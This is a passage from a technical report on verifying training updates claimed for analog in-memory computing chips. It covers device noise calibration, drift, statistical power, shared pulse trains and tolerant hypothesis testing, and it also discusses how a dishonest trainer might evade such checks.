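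A population model gives the probability of each kind of device, while a chip-specific model lists the parameters of the actual devices on one chip. The CMO/HfOx presets are a population model because every weight in the simulated network gets a newly drawn device that does not correspond to any of the 32 devices in the laboratory.

That is sensible for predicting how well a future chip will work. A verifier who wants to check one update closely needs to know which devices performed it. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) uses the simulator XBTorch, in which a simulated chip keeps its own noise pattern from one calculation to the next, as real chips do. For verification, the pattern would also have to come from measurements of the trainer's chip.

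The large data sets also provide less information about the population than the number of devices suggests. The phase-change devices were all on one chip, as were the 512 memristors, and the 32 CMO/HfOx devices were in one array. Such data can show how devices vary within a chip but not how they vary between chips.

*An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) compares several copies of one analog chip, which is rare. The team ran a classifier ten times on each of five chips. Repeated runs on a chip had a standard deviation below 0.14%, while the gap between a chip's average result and the software version ranged from 0.84% to 2.18%. The best and worst chips therefore differed by about ten times the run-to-run spread. This chip computes with capacitors and only runs networks that are already trained, so the ratio may be different for training on memristors. Still,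 the result suggests that even a very careful calibration of one chip may fit another badly. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) similarly concludes that users of analog chips need to train, or at least fine-tune, a model on the specific system that will run it.

Measuring every device is feasible if the chip can do it in parallel. In Falcone and colleagues' set-up, a programming pulse took 2.5 microseconds and a reading took 300 microseconds. At those speeds, applying the tutorial's 600 pulses to each device in a tile of 262,144, with a reading after each pulse, would take about 13 hours one device at a time. Pulsing and reading all 512 devices in a row at once would cut the time for the whole tile to about a minute and a half.

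The measurement also wears the chip. It uses 600 pulses, whereas standard backpropagation needed 378 per phase-change device in simulations by Dupuis and colleagues, so a full calibration could wear the devices more than the training run it is meant to check.

### How far simulations are from hardware

The most useful experiment for a verifier would start a chip and its simulator from the same weights, send both the same pulses, and test whether the measured weight changes are consistent with the simulated distribution. No published study appears to have done this over a whole training run, though existing comparisons cover parts of the problem.

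For pulse responses, one of the closest matches is in *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors*, from November 2026. Over 33,040 pulses up and down the device's range, the model's typical error was 36.2 µS, or 0.84%. With stronger pulses, the error rose to 150.2 µS, or 2.90%.

An error below 1% is small enough for many circuit designs. But this error, 36.2 µS, is more than 1,100 times the cycle-to-cycle spread of 31.9 nS that the same paper reports. The ratio probably overstates the problem for short updates, because an error that changes slowly along the curve mostly cancels when the verifier subtracts two nearby conductances. The verifier would need the error in the predicted change over, say, 10 or 100 pulses, and can't calculate that from the error of the whole curve.

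*Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast model of how one column of a tile performs multiplications. The model predicted an error of 2.51% in the column's output, and a much slower circuit simulation gave 2.54%. The two also agreed closely on how the current changed during a multiplication. However, this comparison was with another simulation, and only the read noise came from measured devices.

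Most of the circuit error in that study came from voltage lost along the wires. The weights and inputs determine this loss, so repeating the same multiplication produces the same loss. A verifier can therefore calculate the loss and subtract it, rather than model it as noise and make the acceptance region wider than necessary.

Finished chips can have larger errors than software predicts. For the five capacitive chips, software predicted an error of 0.39% from the circuit layout. The measured errors were two to six times as large, and the team attributes the differences between chips to manufacturing.

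The phase-change study has the most thorough comparison on a single chip. Its model reproduced the distributions of stored conductances at four times during a day and the network's accuracy over the same period. Measured accuracy started at 93.75% and stayed above 92.6% with one drift correction factor per layer. This is good evidence that the model describes how programmed weights age, but it does not test how the model represents training pulses.

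*Analog Alchemy* (2024) describes training a recurrent spiking network, whose units communicate through brief pulses, on a phase-change chip called HERMES. Researchers first tested the network in a simulation with the hardware's constraints. On the chip, it performed about as well as a network trained with 32-bit digital numbers.

But similar performance is weak evidence that a noise model is right, as the results for the two simulated ECRAM devices suggested. The phase-change team got nearly the same accuracy with a broad range of noise levels in training, and even when they added noise to the input images instead of the weights. Falcone and colleagues cut the simulated pulse noise from 90% of a step to 20%, which reduces the spread over ten pulses from 2.8 steps to 0.6, but accuracy on handwritten digits rose by less than 0.7 percentage points.

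The missing experiment looks practical on a small scale. Renaudineau and colleagues needed 6.5 hours to train their bear classifier on a physical array, mostly because the laboratory instruments addressed the devices one at a time. A simulation calibrated to the same type of device took 11 seconds, so 999 simulated runs would take about three hours. The team's training procedure also rereads the devices after each update and logs the results, so it already collects the kind of data this comparison needs.

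### Why a calibration expires

A calibration describes the devices as they were during the measurement, and some of its figures go out of date within minutes. Falcone and colleagues programmed their memristors until each was within 0.2% of its target. The standard deviation of conductance at each level was then below 0.1 µS, but ten minutes later it was 0.6 µS. After an hour, the average conductance had fallen by about 0.7 µS. A verifier who used the spread from the final programming step would underestimate the spread ten minutes later by a factor of at least six.

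Models have to extrapolate over longer periods. The team measured one conductance level for a week, then fitted a straight line to conductance against the logarithm of time to predict the next ten years. The phase-change devices drifted with an average exponent of 0.06, losing about 20% of their conductance between 25 and 1,000 seconds after programming. Without correction, this drift reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

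Random telegraph noise makes a device's conductance jump back and forth between levels, typically because a defect in the material captures and releases an electron. If a device jumps once an hour on average, a ten-minute calibration has an 85% chance of recording only one level, and the next jump will then look like a change in the weight. Le Gallo and colleagues explain that the kit usually represents such slow fluctuations with a normal distribution, which has no separate levels.

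Heavy tails cause a similar problem, because a calibration may be too short to include the largest steps. If one pulse in 10,000 causes an extreme jump, a 600-pulse calibration will record one on only about 6% of devices. A single update that sends ten pulses to every device on a 262,144-device tile will cause about 262 such jumps. The laboratory can still estimate how common the jumps are by pooling the measurements of all the devices, but it can't tell from most devices' own records whether they are prone to jumping.

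Temperature changes the physics of the device. The molecular memristor has an energy barrier of 130 millielectronvolts between two of its states. By the standard formula for thermally activated processes, a device would cross such a barrier about 18% more often at 35 °C than at 25 °C. Falcone and colleagues took their measurements at room temperature, but they cite earlier tests of similar devices, which drifted by less than 4% in 72 hours at 85 °C. Those tests suggest that heat has little effect on stored weights, but a pulse could still have a different effect on a hot device. A verifier would want a temperature log from the training run and calibrations that cover the same temperature range.

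Wear changes both the average response and the noise. In the hafnium-oxide devices that Roldán and colleagues describe, the first cycles varied much more than later ones, and the gap between the high and low conductance states narrowed slightly with use. Laboratories often cycle devices before they start measuring. In Hennen's 2022 study, the memristor went through 2.4 million cycles before the million that were recorded and analysed. A model fitted to such data describes a well-used device, but a new chip may be noisier at the start of training.

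The verifier could calibrate the chip before and after the run. If the two sets of parameters agree, gradual ageing probably had little effect in between. If they differ, the verifier knows that the devices changed but not when, and has to allow for any plausible path from one set to the other. Two calibrations also can't rule out a temporary change that had disappeared by the second one, such as a few hours at a higher temperature.

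## Statistical power when the noise model is correct

Even if the simulator gives exactly the right distribution and the calibration is up to date, the verifier cannot catch every false claim. Honest results vary from run to run, and a trainer can hide a small enough falsehood in that variation. The largest falsehood that can be hidden this way depends on the number of weights, whether their errors are independent, and how many honest updates the verifier can tolerate rejecting by mistake.

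### False alarms, power and effect size

Power is the probability that a test rejects a claim that is false by a given amount. Power depends on that amount, because large falsehoods are easier to detect than small ones.

The effect size $d$ is the number of standard deviations by which a falsehood shifts one weight's residual. In the earlier example of ten devices whose changes were all slightly too high, $d$ averaged 1.3.

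*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses these terms for a different check, which infers from a data centre's power use whether it is training a large model. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs at a false alarm rate of 1%. Its detection rate was within 0.04 of the Neyman–Pearson optimum, the highest statistical power that any test can reach at a given false alarm rate when both hypotheses are fully specified.

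For an analog update, the optimum is easy to calculate if the residuals $r_i$ are independent and follow a bell curve, and if the falsehood shifts all $N$ of them by $d$ in a direction the verifier knows. The best test then adds up the residuals:

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_i r_i.$$

For an honest update, $Z$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the false one, its mean is $d\sqrt{N}$. If the verifier rejects when $Z$ exceeds a threshold $z_\alpha$, then

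$$\text{power} = \Phi\!\left(d\sqrt{N} - z_\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $x$. Call $d\sqrt{N}$ the signal. A false alarm rate of one in a million requires a threshold of 4.75, and a power of 95% requires the signal to exceed the threshold by another 1.64. The signal therefore has to be at least 6.40.

### What one tile can reveal

A tile of 512 by 512 devices has 262,144 weights, so $\sqrt{N}$ is 512. The smallest shift the test reliably detects is $6.40/512$, or about 0.0125 standard deviations per weight, which is far too small to notice in any single device.

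In the example where every device receives 100 pulses, a shift of that size corresponds to an error of about 0.04% in the learning rate if the verifier has perfect readings and knows each device's step size. The corresponding error is about 0.4% if the verifier knows only the type of chip, and about 0.8% if it knows each device's step size but has only one noisy reading of each weight before and after the update. Pooling data from the whole tile therefore makes up for very poor readings, as long as the falsehood affects all the weights in a predictable way.

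Often the verifier doesn't know the direction. Upward and downward shifts would cancel in the sum, so the verifier can add up the squared residuals instead. For an honest update, this total has mean $N$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2N}$. A shift of $d$ in either direction adds $d^2$ per weight on average, so the signal is

$$\frac{N d^2}{\sqrt{2N}} = d^2\sqrt{\frac{N}{2}}.$$

The smallest detectable $d^2$ is therefore about $6.4\sqrt{2/N}$, which gives a $d$ of about 0.13 for the tile, more than ten times the threshold for a known direction. Quadrupling the number of devices halves the threshold for a known direction but lowers the threshold for unknown directions by only 29%.

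A cleverer test could not close this gap. If each weight's shift is equally likely to be up or down, the power of any test exceeds its false alarm rate by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\cosh(d^2)^N - 1}.$$

For a shift of 0.0125 on every weight of the tile, the limit is about 0.03. Statisticians call the study of such limits minimax signal detection. It determines how large a shift must be for a test to detect it even in the worst case. *A unified treatment for non-asymptotic and asymptotic approaches to minimax signal detection* (2014) shows that, under mild conditions, bounds for a fixed noise level give the same rates as calculations for vanishing noise.

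The table gives the smallest detectable shifts at a false alarm rate of one in a million and 95% power. The last row uses tolerance intervals wide enough to cover all 262,144 weights at once.

| Falsehood | Test | Shift per affected weight |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known direction | Sum of residuals | 0.0125 |
| All weights, unknown directions | Sum of squared residuals | 0.13 |
| One weight | Tolerance intervals | 8.6 |

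### Devices that share pulses

These figures assume independent residuals. In-memory gradient descent breaks that assumption, because devices on the same row or column share a pulse train.

In this example, a tile has pulse trains of 31 slots, an average of 0.1 coincidences per weight, and a pulse-to-pulse spread of 30%. The trainer uses a learning rate 10% below the declared one, so pulses coincide 10% less often than claimed. The verifier has perfect readings and knows each device's average step. It adds up the changes across the tile, counting each change as positive if it goes in the claimed direction.

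The claimed update should move the weights by 26,214 steps in total, and about 2,621 of them are missing. The signal is 2,621 divided by the standard deviation of the honest total. The verifier can calculate that standard deviation in three ways, which give very different results.

If it treats the weights as independent, the variance formula from the discussion of simulators gives each weight a variance, in squared steps, of

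$$0.1 \times 0.3^2 + 0.1\left(1 - \frac{0.1}{31}\right) = 0.109.$$

The standard deviation is 0.33 per weight and 169 for the whole tile, so the signal is 15.5 standard deviations. Li and colleagues likewise derive the variance of pulse noise for one weight at a time. Such a formula can be right for every weight but give the wrong variance for their sum, because it leaves out correlations between weights.

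To include them, let the pulse probability be the same on every row and column. It has to be $a = \sqrt{0.1/31} = 0.057$. In any one slot, the number of rows that pulse has mean $\mu = 512a = 29.1$ and variance $v = 512a(1-a) = 27.4$, and the same is true of the columns. If $R$ rows and $C$ columns pulse in a slot, they produce $RC$ coincidences, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(RC) = (\mu^2 + v)^2 - \mu^4 = 2\mu^2 v + v^2 \approx 47{,}100.$$

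Over 31 slots, this adds up to about 1,461,000. The devices' own randomness contributes only $26{,}214 \times 0.3^2 = 2{,}359$. The standard deviation of the total is therefore 1,210 steps, and the signal is 2.2.

If the trainer discloses the pulse generator's seed, the only remaining randomness comes from the devices. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2{,}359} = 48.6$ steps, and the signal rises to 54.

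| Calculation | Standard deviation of the total (steps) | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights treated as independent (wrong) | 169 | 15.5 |
| Shared trains, seed unknown | 1,210 | 2.2 |
| Shared trains, seed disclosed | 48.6 | 54 |

The signal is weak without the seed because the tile has 262,144 devices but only 1,024 pulse trains, averaging fewer than two pulses each. The row and column pulse counts each vary by about 3.2% by chance. Together they make the total vary by 4.6%, so a 10% shortfall is only about twice the chance variation.

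With a signal of 2.2, the test has a power of 44% at a false alarm rate of 1%, and about 0.5% at a rate of one in a million. A verifier who assumed independence, and so used a standard deviation of 169, would instead reject about a quarter of honest updates at a threshold of 4.75 when testing for totals that were too small.

Better measurements would not help much. Even if the verifier could observe every pulse on every row and column, the best test would have a signal of only 2.24, because an honest run can by chance produce nearly the same pulses as a run with a slightly lower learning rate. The verifier can instead combine several updates. If the trainer uses the wrong learning rate every time, the signal grows with the square root of the number of updates, so nine updates would be enough for 95% power at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

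Disclosing the seed strengthens the signal as much as using about 620 times as many updates. The gain is smaller for language models. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a verifier without the shared seed needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect some faults, such as compressed weights.

The trainer must not choose the seed. About one seed in 66 gives a total at least 10% below average, so a trainer could try seeds until it found one, declare it and run the training exactly as declared. The update would then pass every test. The verifier can prevent this by choosing the seed after the trainer has committed to the data and settings.

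### How the pulse generator affects the signal

When the verifier doesn't know the seed, details of the pulse generator, such as the length of the pulse trains, matter a great deal. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths, keeping the average at 0.1 coincidences per weight.

| Slots per train | Average pulses per train | Signal for a 10% shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
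| 31 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Longer trains contain more pulses, so chance has less effect on the pulse count. But engineers choose the length for accuracy and speed. Gokmen, Onen and Haensch (2017), in *Training Deep Convolutional Neural Networks with Resistive Cross-Point Devices*, simulated a network that reads handwritten digits and found that trains of 40 slots were no more accurate than trains of ten, while a single slot reduced the error rate from about 1.7% to 1.3%. A single slot would also have been the worst setting for a verifier without the seed. According to Le Gallo and colleagues, AIHWKit by default adjusts the length during training and treats 31 as a maximum, so small updates may well use shorter trains than in this example.

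The signal also depends on the balance between rows and columns. Late in training, many inputs are close to one while the errors are close to zero. Gokmen and colleagues point out that a rare pulse for one error then coincides with pulses from many inputs, so a whole line of devices changes at once. If the pulse probabilities in the example were 0.5 for the inputs and 0.0065 for the errors, the average update would stay the same but the signal would fall from 2.2 to 1.0. Their remedy, update management, rescales the inputs and errors so that both have similar pulse probabilities. They introduced it to improve training, but it would also help a verifier.

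The most extreme case comes from a design that saves chip space by using only two random number generators per tile, which Gokmen and Vlasov found did not reduce accuracy in their simulations. If one generator serves all the rows and the other all the columns, rows with equal inputs pulse at the same moments. If inputs and errors were equal throughout such a tile, about 90% of updates would move no weights and the rest would move every weight. The signal for a 10% shortfall would then be 0.03 without the seed, but a verifier with the seed would know which updates should have moved the weights and could test those.

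### The effect of noisy readings

The signal of 54 also depends on perfect readings. An average change of 0.1 steps moves the weight by only 0.0001, while the difference between two noisy readings has a standard deviation of about 0.067. If the verifier reads each weight once before the update and once after, the signal falls to about 0.26, even if the verifier gives more influence to the devices that should have received more pulses.

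Raising it to 6.4 would take about 640 readings of each weight before the update and 640 after, if the verifier reads one row at a time. Driving all the rows together with patterns of +1 and −1, as described earlier, would reduce this to about 30 full readings before and 30 after.

The verifier could instead wait more steps between readings. With single readings, a signal of 6.4 takes about 80 steps if each weight keeps moving in the same direction, and about 630 if the directions are random from step to step, because much of the change then cancels. Both numbers assume that the trainer logs the converters' outputs, so that the verifier can work out the claimed pulses for every step in between.

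### Ten million checks

Even with a false alarm rate of one in a million per check, a long training run can produce several false alarms. If the trainer uses 1,000 tiles for 10,000 steps and the verifier checks every tile at every step, there are ten million checks, and about ten of them would reject an honest update.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole run below 1%, the verifier can divide the 1% among the checks:

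$$\frac{0.01}{10{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-9}.$$

This rule, the Bonferroni correction, works even if the checks are correlated, which matters here because neighbouring updates share a reading.

Lowering the false-alarm rate from one in a million to one in a billion reduces power surprisingly little. The threshold rises from 4.75 to 6.00 standard deviations, and the signal needed for 95% power rises from 6.40 to 7.64. On the 512 by 512 tile, the smallest detectable shift in a known direction rises from 0.0125 to 0.0149. With shared trains and no seed, the verifier needs 13 updates instead of 9 to detect the 10% shortfall.

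Making false alarms very rare reduces the test's power only slightly, because the tails of a bell curve shrink so quickly. The calculation relies on the noise model being right about results that occur once in a billion honest updates, where errors in the model would affect it most.

### The cost of simulated p-values

Ranking the claimed update among simulated ones gives a p-value, the probability that an honest update would look at least as extreme as the claimed one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain how to calculate it correctly. If $b$ out of $m$ simulated results are at least as extreme as the claimed one, then

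$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

The smallest possible value is $1/(m+1)$, so 999 simulations can never justify a false alarm rate below one in a thousand.

The more obvious formula, $b/m$, gives a p-value of zero whenever the claimed result is more extreme than every simulated one. This happens to one honest update in $m+1$, and the verifier would reject that update at any threshold. In a genetics example from Phipson and Smyth, researchers who test 30,000 genes with 1,000 simulations each would get about 30 p-values of zero even if no gene had any effect. A verifier who made the same mistake in ten million checks, with 999 simulations each, would reject about 10,000 honest updates.

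To reach one in a billion, the verifier needs at least 999,999,999 simulations for a check. Rasch and colleagues report that one simulated pass through 50,000 small colour training images with a medium-sized network takes 60 seconds, or about 1.2 milliseconds per image. At that speed, simulating the update for a single image a billion times would take about two weeks. A more detailed model would take longer. When Luquin and colleagues added their circuit and device models to AIHWKit, running a trained network in the simulator took about ten times as long.

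The verifier can avoid most of this work by stopping early. It simulates until one result is at least as extreme as the claimed one, and then accepts the claim. It rejects only if no such result appears in all 999,999,999 simulations. The false alarm rate is still exactly one in a billion, but honest updates are cheap to check. An honest result is more extreme than the first $k$ simulated ones with probability $1/(k+1)$, so the expected number of simulations is

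$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m} \approx \ln m + 0.58,$$

or about 21. Only a rejection requires the full billion.

Another shortcut is to run about 1,000 simulations, estimate the mean and standard deviation of the summary number, and assume it follows a bell curve. This is risky even with a perfect simulator. With 1,000 simulations, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 2%, and an underestimate that large roughly doubles the false alarm rate at a threshold of six standard deviations. The shape of the distribution can matter more. In the example with shared trains, the distribution of the total is so slightly lopsided that 1,000 simulations would barely reveal it, but honest runs produce totals more than six standard deviations above the mean roughly ten times as often as a bell curve predicts.

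### Checking a random sample

The verifier doesn't have to check every step. The earlier formula for random spot checks still applies, except that a statistical test catches a false step only with probability $\pi$, its power. If a fraction $f$ of the steps are false, the chance that $k$ checks catch at least one is

$$1 - (1 - f\pi)^k.$$

If 1% of steps are false and each check has a power of 90%, the probability of catching at least one false step in 300 checks is $1 - 0.991^{300}$, or about 0.93. Checking only a sample also reduces the problem of repeated testing. With 300 checks instead of ten million, the verifier can allow a false alarm rate of one in 30,000 per check, which requires at most 29,999 simulations.

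| False steps | Power per check | Chance that 300 checks catch at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 93% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 24% |
| 100% | 3.4% | over 99.99% |

The last row is for a learning rate 10% too low at every step, with shared trains and no seed, at the false alarm rate of one in 30,000. Each check is nearly useless alone, but 300 of them almost always catch the trainer. Kimpson and colleagues found something similar for power meters. An operator who greatly varied the work in each training step could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, their method still caught at least 87% of such runs, at a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

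*SciCheck* tested random sampling on digital training. In its fabricated runs, the forger skipped some segments and submitted the same checkpoint as both the start and the end of each. If a tenth of a run's segments are fabricated, then by the formula ten checks should miss the fabrication at most 35% of the time, and 29 checks should catch it at least 95% of the time. In one experiment with ten checks, 22 of 45 such runs passed. In 21 of these, the random draw missed every fabricated segment, which should happen only about 30% of the time for a run of that length. The other run passed because the draw picked a segment that was partly genuine. Runs in which the forger poisoned the data or reversed the updates at every step never passed, because any segment the verifier drew was false.

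Random sampling is likely to miss a falsehood that appears in only a few places. Baker and colleagues describe a "glue-ing" attack, in which a trainer presents segments from different training runs as one continuous run. Only the joins are false. If there is one false join among 10,000 segments, 300 random checks have a 3% chance of including it. They suggest running tests that need little compute on every segment instead. An analog verifier could calculate the summed residuals for every update and run the slower simulations on a random sample. A join between unrelated sets of weights would usually create a discrepancy so large that the summed-residual test would catch it even with a false-positive rate of one in a billion.

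### Large and small false claims

The largest false claims are about work the trainer never did. If the trainer skipped a step, the whole claimed weight change is missing. A test in the claimed direction gives much the same result if the trainer used unrelated data. The weights do move, but if the claimed data and the data actually used would produce unrelated changes, the total movement in the claimed direction is still close to zero.

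Replacing a few examples has a much smaller effect. If an update uses 64 examples that contribute equally and one is replaced, about 1.6% of the change in the claimed direction is missing. The table assumes a single update with the noise from the example with 0.1 coincidences per weight.

| False claim | Missing change | Signal, seed unknown | Signal, seed disclosed | Seed disclosed, single noisy readings |
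|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped step or unrelated data | 100% | 22 | 540 | 2.6 |
| Learning rate 10% too low | 10% | 2.2 | 54 | 0.26 |
| One of 64 examples replaced | 1.6% | 0.34 | 8.4 | 0.04 |
| One of 1,000 examples replaced | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.003 |

If detection requires a signal of 6.4, a verifier with perfect readings can detect a skipped step without the seed, but needs the seed to detect one replaced example in 64. With single noisy readings, one small update is not enough to reveal even a skipped step, so the verifier would have to take more readings or test a longer stretch of training.

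The verifier gets a stronger signal of a replaced example by testing separately for each declared example's effect on the weights. If the 64 examples produce changes of equal size in unrelated directions, the changes partly cancel, and their sum is only eight times as large as each one. A test in the direction of the missing example therefore has an eighth of the signal for a skipped step. With the seed disclosed, that signal is 67, compared with 8.4 for a test of the total change. This method requires 64 tests per update instead of one.

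The test measures only how far the weights are from where they should be, relative to the noise, and a small deviation can still be harmful. A client who fears a backdoor, as in the scenario Srivastava and colleagues describe, may care more about a handful of altered training examples than about a learning rate that is 10% too low.

A trainer who knows which summary number the verifier computes can also cheat in a way that leaves it unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues showed this for a simple test that scores the provider's tokens by the probability the verifier's copy of the model assigns to them. They adjusted the temperature of a model with compressed weights until its average score matched the correct model's, and the test then did little better than chance. An analog trainer could similarly use the wrong data for part of the run and raise the learning rate until the total change in the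 claimed direction looked right. The verifier would do better to combine several tests, including some whose directions it draws at random after the trainer has committed to the weights.

Finally, the trainer can spread a falsehood over many updates. If the goal is to push the weights a fixed distance in some direction, spreading the push evenly over $k$ updates divides the signal in each one by $k$. Pooling the updates multiplies the signal by only $\sqrt{k}$, so the combined signal is still $\sqrt{k}$ times smaller than if the trainer had made the whole push in one update. For example, a push that would give a signal of 10 in one update gives a combined signal of 1 over 100 updates. At a false alarm rate of 1%, even a verifier who knew the exact direction would then miss the push about 90% of the time.

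## Statistical power when the noise model is wrong or incomplete

A test gains power with every extra weight and update only if the noise model is exactly right. In practice, the model's distribution always differs somewhat from the real hardware's, and this difference is called model error. A test sensitive enough to detect small falsehoods also detects small model errors, so it rejects honest updates. More data makes this worse, because the test can detect smaller differences while the error in the verifier's prediction stays the same.

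### How much a 1% error matters

On the 512 by 512 tile with disclosed pulse trains and perfect readings, the claimed pulses should move the weights by 26,214 steps in total, with a standard deviation of 48.6. If real pulses are 1% smaller on average than the noise model assumes, an honest update falls short by 262 steps, or 5.4 standard deviations. A test for low totals, with a nominal false alarm rate of one in a million, would then reject about 74% of honest updates.

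If a chip's real pulses are 1% smaller than the noise model assumes, training at the declared learning rate looks the same as an update 1% smaller than claimed on a chip that matches the model. If the pulses are 1% larger than assumed, a trainer who uses a learning rate 1% below the declared one produces almost exactly the predicted total update and passes the test.

Pooling updates doesn't separate the two explanations. Over $T$ updates, a relative error $\varepsilon$ in the average step shifts the pooled total of an honest trainer by

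$$5.4 \times \frac{\varepsilon}{1\%} \times \sqrt{T}$$

standard deviations. An error of 0.1% is hard to notice in one update, where it causes a shift of 0.54, but over 100 updates the shift is 5.4. Liu and Briol (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, describe this as a general problem with goodness-of-fit tests. Since "all models are wrong", such a test ends up rejecting any model once the sample is large enough.

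A model can also have the right averages but leave out a source of noise. Suppose small changes in the supply voltage make all the pulses in an update larger or smaller together, by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3%. This adds noise with a standard deviation of 79 steps to the total, which raises the total's standard deviation from 48.6 steps to 92. The false alarm rate rises from one in a million to about one in 160. For a single device, this fluctuation is only a hundredth of the pulse-to-pulse noise, so a laboratory measuring devices one at a time could easily miss it.

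The sum of squared residuals is sensitive to errors in the assumed variance. If the true variance is larger than assumed by a fraction $v$, the sum for an honest update rises by $Nv$, which is

$$\frac{Nv}{\sqrt{2N}} = v\sqrt{\frac{N}{2}}$$

standard deviations. For the tile, $\sqrt{N/2}$ is 362. An error of 1.8% in the variance therefore produces a shift of 6.4, the whole signal that the test needs to detect a false claim.

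Estimating a variance to within about 1% takes about 20,000 measurements, because the relative error from $n$ independent measurements of a normally distributed quantity is typically $\sqrt{2/n}$. The phase-change data described earlier, with 10,000 devices at each conductance level, would leave an error of 1.4%, enough to shift the test statistic by 5.1 standard deviations.

Together, the two formulas imply that calibration error typically causes a shift of $\sqrt{N/n}$ standard deviations, so the calibration needs many more measurements ($n$) than the test has weights ($N$). To keep the shift to a tenth of a standard deviation on one tile, the laboratory would need about 26 million measurements. Heavy tails raise the number further. If the fourth moment of the noise is ten times the square of its variance, instead of three times as for a bell curve, reaching a 1% error takes about 90,000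 measurements instead of 20,000.

Errors shared by all devices affect a test of the total more than errors that are independent between devices. If the laboratory measures each device's average step with 200 pulses, each estimate is off by about 2%, but these independent errors mostly cancel across the tile and shift the total by only about 3.6 steps. Temperature could cause a shared error. In the molecular memristor discussed earlier, the crossing rate rises 18% over 10 °C, or about 1.7% per degree. If the effect of a pulse changed with temperature at the same rate, a chip 0.6 °C cooler than during calibration would have the 1% error in the example.

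### Rejecting honest trainers or missing small falsehoods

A verifier who knows the noise model may be wrong can either keep the narrow acceptance region and reject honest trainers, or widen the region and miss falsehoods no larger than the model error.

Suppose the assumed average step could be off by as much as $\varepsilon$ in either direction. To protect honest trainers, the verifier has to accept totals that are $\varepsilon$ too small, plus the usual allowance for noise. But the model could also be wrong in the direction that hides $\varepsilon$ of a real shortfall. At a false alarm rate of one in a million, the smallest shortfall that the verifier is sure to detect with 95% power is therefore

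$$f_{\min} = 2\varepsilon + \frac{6.4\,\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in one update's total, here 0.185%.

| Updates pooled | No model error | Error up to 0.1% | Error up to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 0.32% | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.012% | 0.21% | 2.0% |

Pooling 10,000 updates makes the test 100 times more sensitive if the model is exact. If the model could be off by 1%, the same data lower the detection threshold only from 3.2% to 2.0%, and more data cannot lower it further. The test would still catch a large falsehood, such as a skipped training step, even if the assumed pulse size could be wrong by 30%.

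The verifier can also report how much a rejection depends on the model. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "tolerance factor", the largest model error at which the test would still reject. If the total in the example is 10% too small, the factor is about 9.1%, so a trainer who disputes the rejection has to argue that the model is wrong by more than that. If the total is 1% too small, the factor is 0.12%, and few calibrations could be accurate enough to support the rejection.

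### The price of tolerance

Tolerant testing is the statistical theory of this choice. An ordinary test asks whether the data come from a given distribution $P_0$. A tolerant test asks whether they come from any distribution close to it. In the notation of Kania and colleagues, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: d(P, P_0) \le \varepsilon_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: d(P, P_0) \ge \varepsilon_1,$$

where $P$ is the real distribution, $d$ is a measure of distance, $\varepsilon_0$ is the tolerated error and $\varepsilon_1$ is the smallest deviation the test has to detect. Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld introduced the version that computer scientists study in 2006.

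Tolerance can require many more samples when the verifier makes no assumption about what a deviation looks like. With $k$ possible outcomes, testing exact agreement takes on the order of $\sqrt{k}$ samples, a bound that Paninski proved in 2008 for the uniform distribution, where all outcomes are equally likely. Gregory and Paul Valiant showed that testing approximate agreement takes on the order of $k/\log k$ samples. Their paper *Estimating the Unseen* proves the same rate for estimating a distribution's entropy and the number of outcomes it can produce.

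A test that counts collisions, meaning pairs of samples with the same outcome, shows why this gap exists. Among 10,000 equally likely outcomes, two samples collide with probability 1 in 10,000. Any unevenness raises that probability, and a few hundred samples can be enough to detect a large increase. Suppose the verifier wants to tolerate small errors. Giving one outcome an extra 1% of the total probability keeps the distribution close to uniform but doubles the collision rate. Making half the outcomes 50% too likely and the other half 50% too rare moves the distribution much further from uniform but raises the collision rate by only 25%. Because the acceptable distribution produces more collisions than the unacceptable one, a tolerant test needs more information than the number of collisions.

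Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out what happens between the two extremes. Up to constants and one logarithmic factor, the required number of samples is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon_1^2} + \frac{k}{\log k}\,\max\left\{\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\varepsilon_1^2},\ \left(\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\varepsilon_1^2}\right)^2\right\}.$$

The distance here is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Tolerating an error up to the smaller of $1/\sqrt{k}$ and $\varepsilon_1/k^{1/4}$ takes the same order of samples as testing for exact agreement. For $k = 10{,}000$ outcomes and a deviation of $\varepsilon_1 = 0.1$, that limit is 0.01, and the verifier needs about 10,000 samples if constants are ignored. Tolerating an error of 0.05 raises the number to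 between roughly 37,000 and 260,000.

When an analog verifier checks how the errors of several devices depend on one another, one update could show that the noise model is not exactly right without showing whether it is nearly right. Suppose every device receives many pulses, and the verifier sorts each residual into one of 100 equally likely bins and looks at devices in groups of four. Each group then has 100 million possible outcomes, and the tile provides 65,536 groups. That is enough to test exact agreement, which takes on the order of 10,000 groups, but far too few to test approximate agreement, which takes roughly 5 million.

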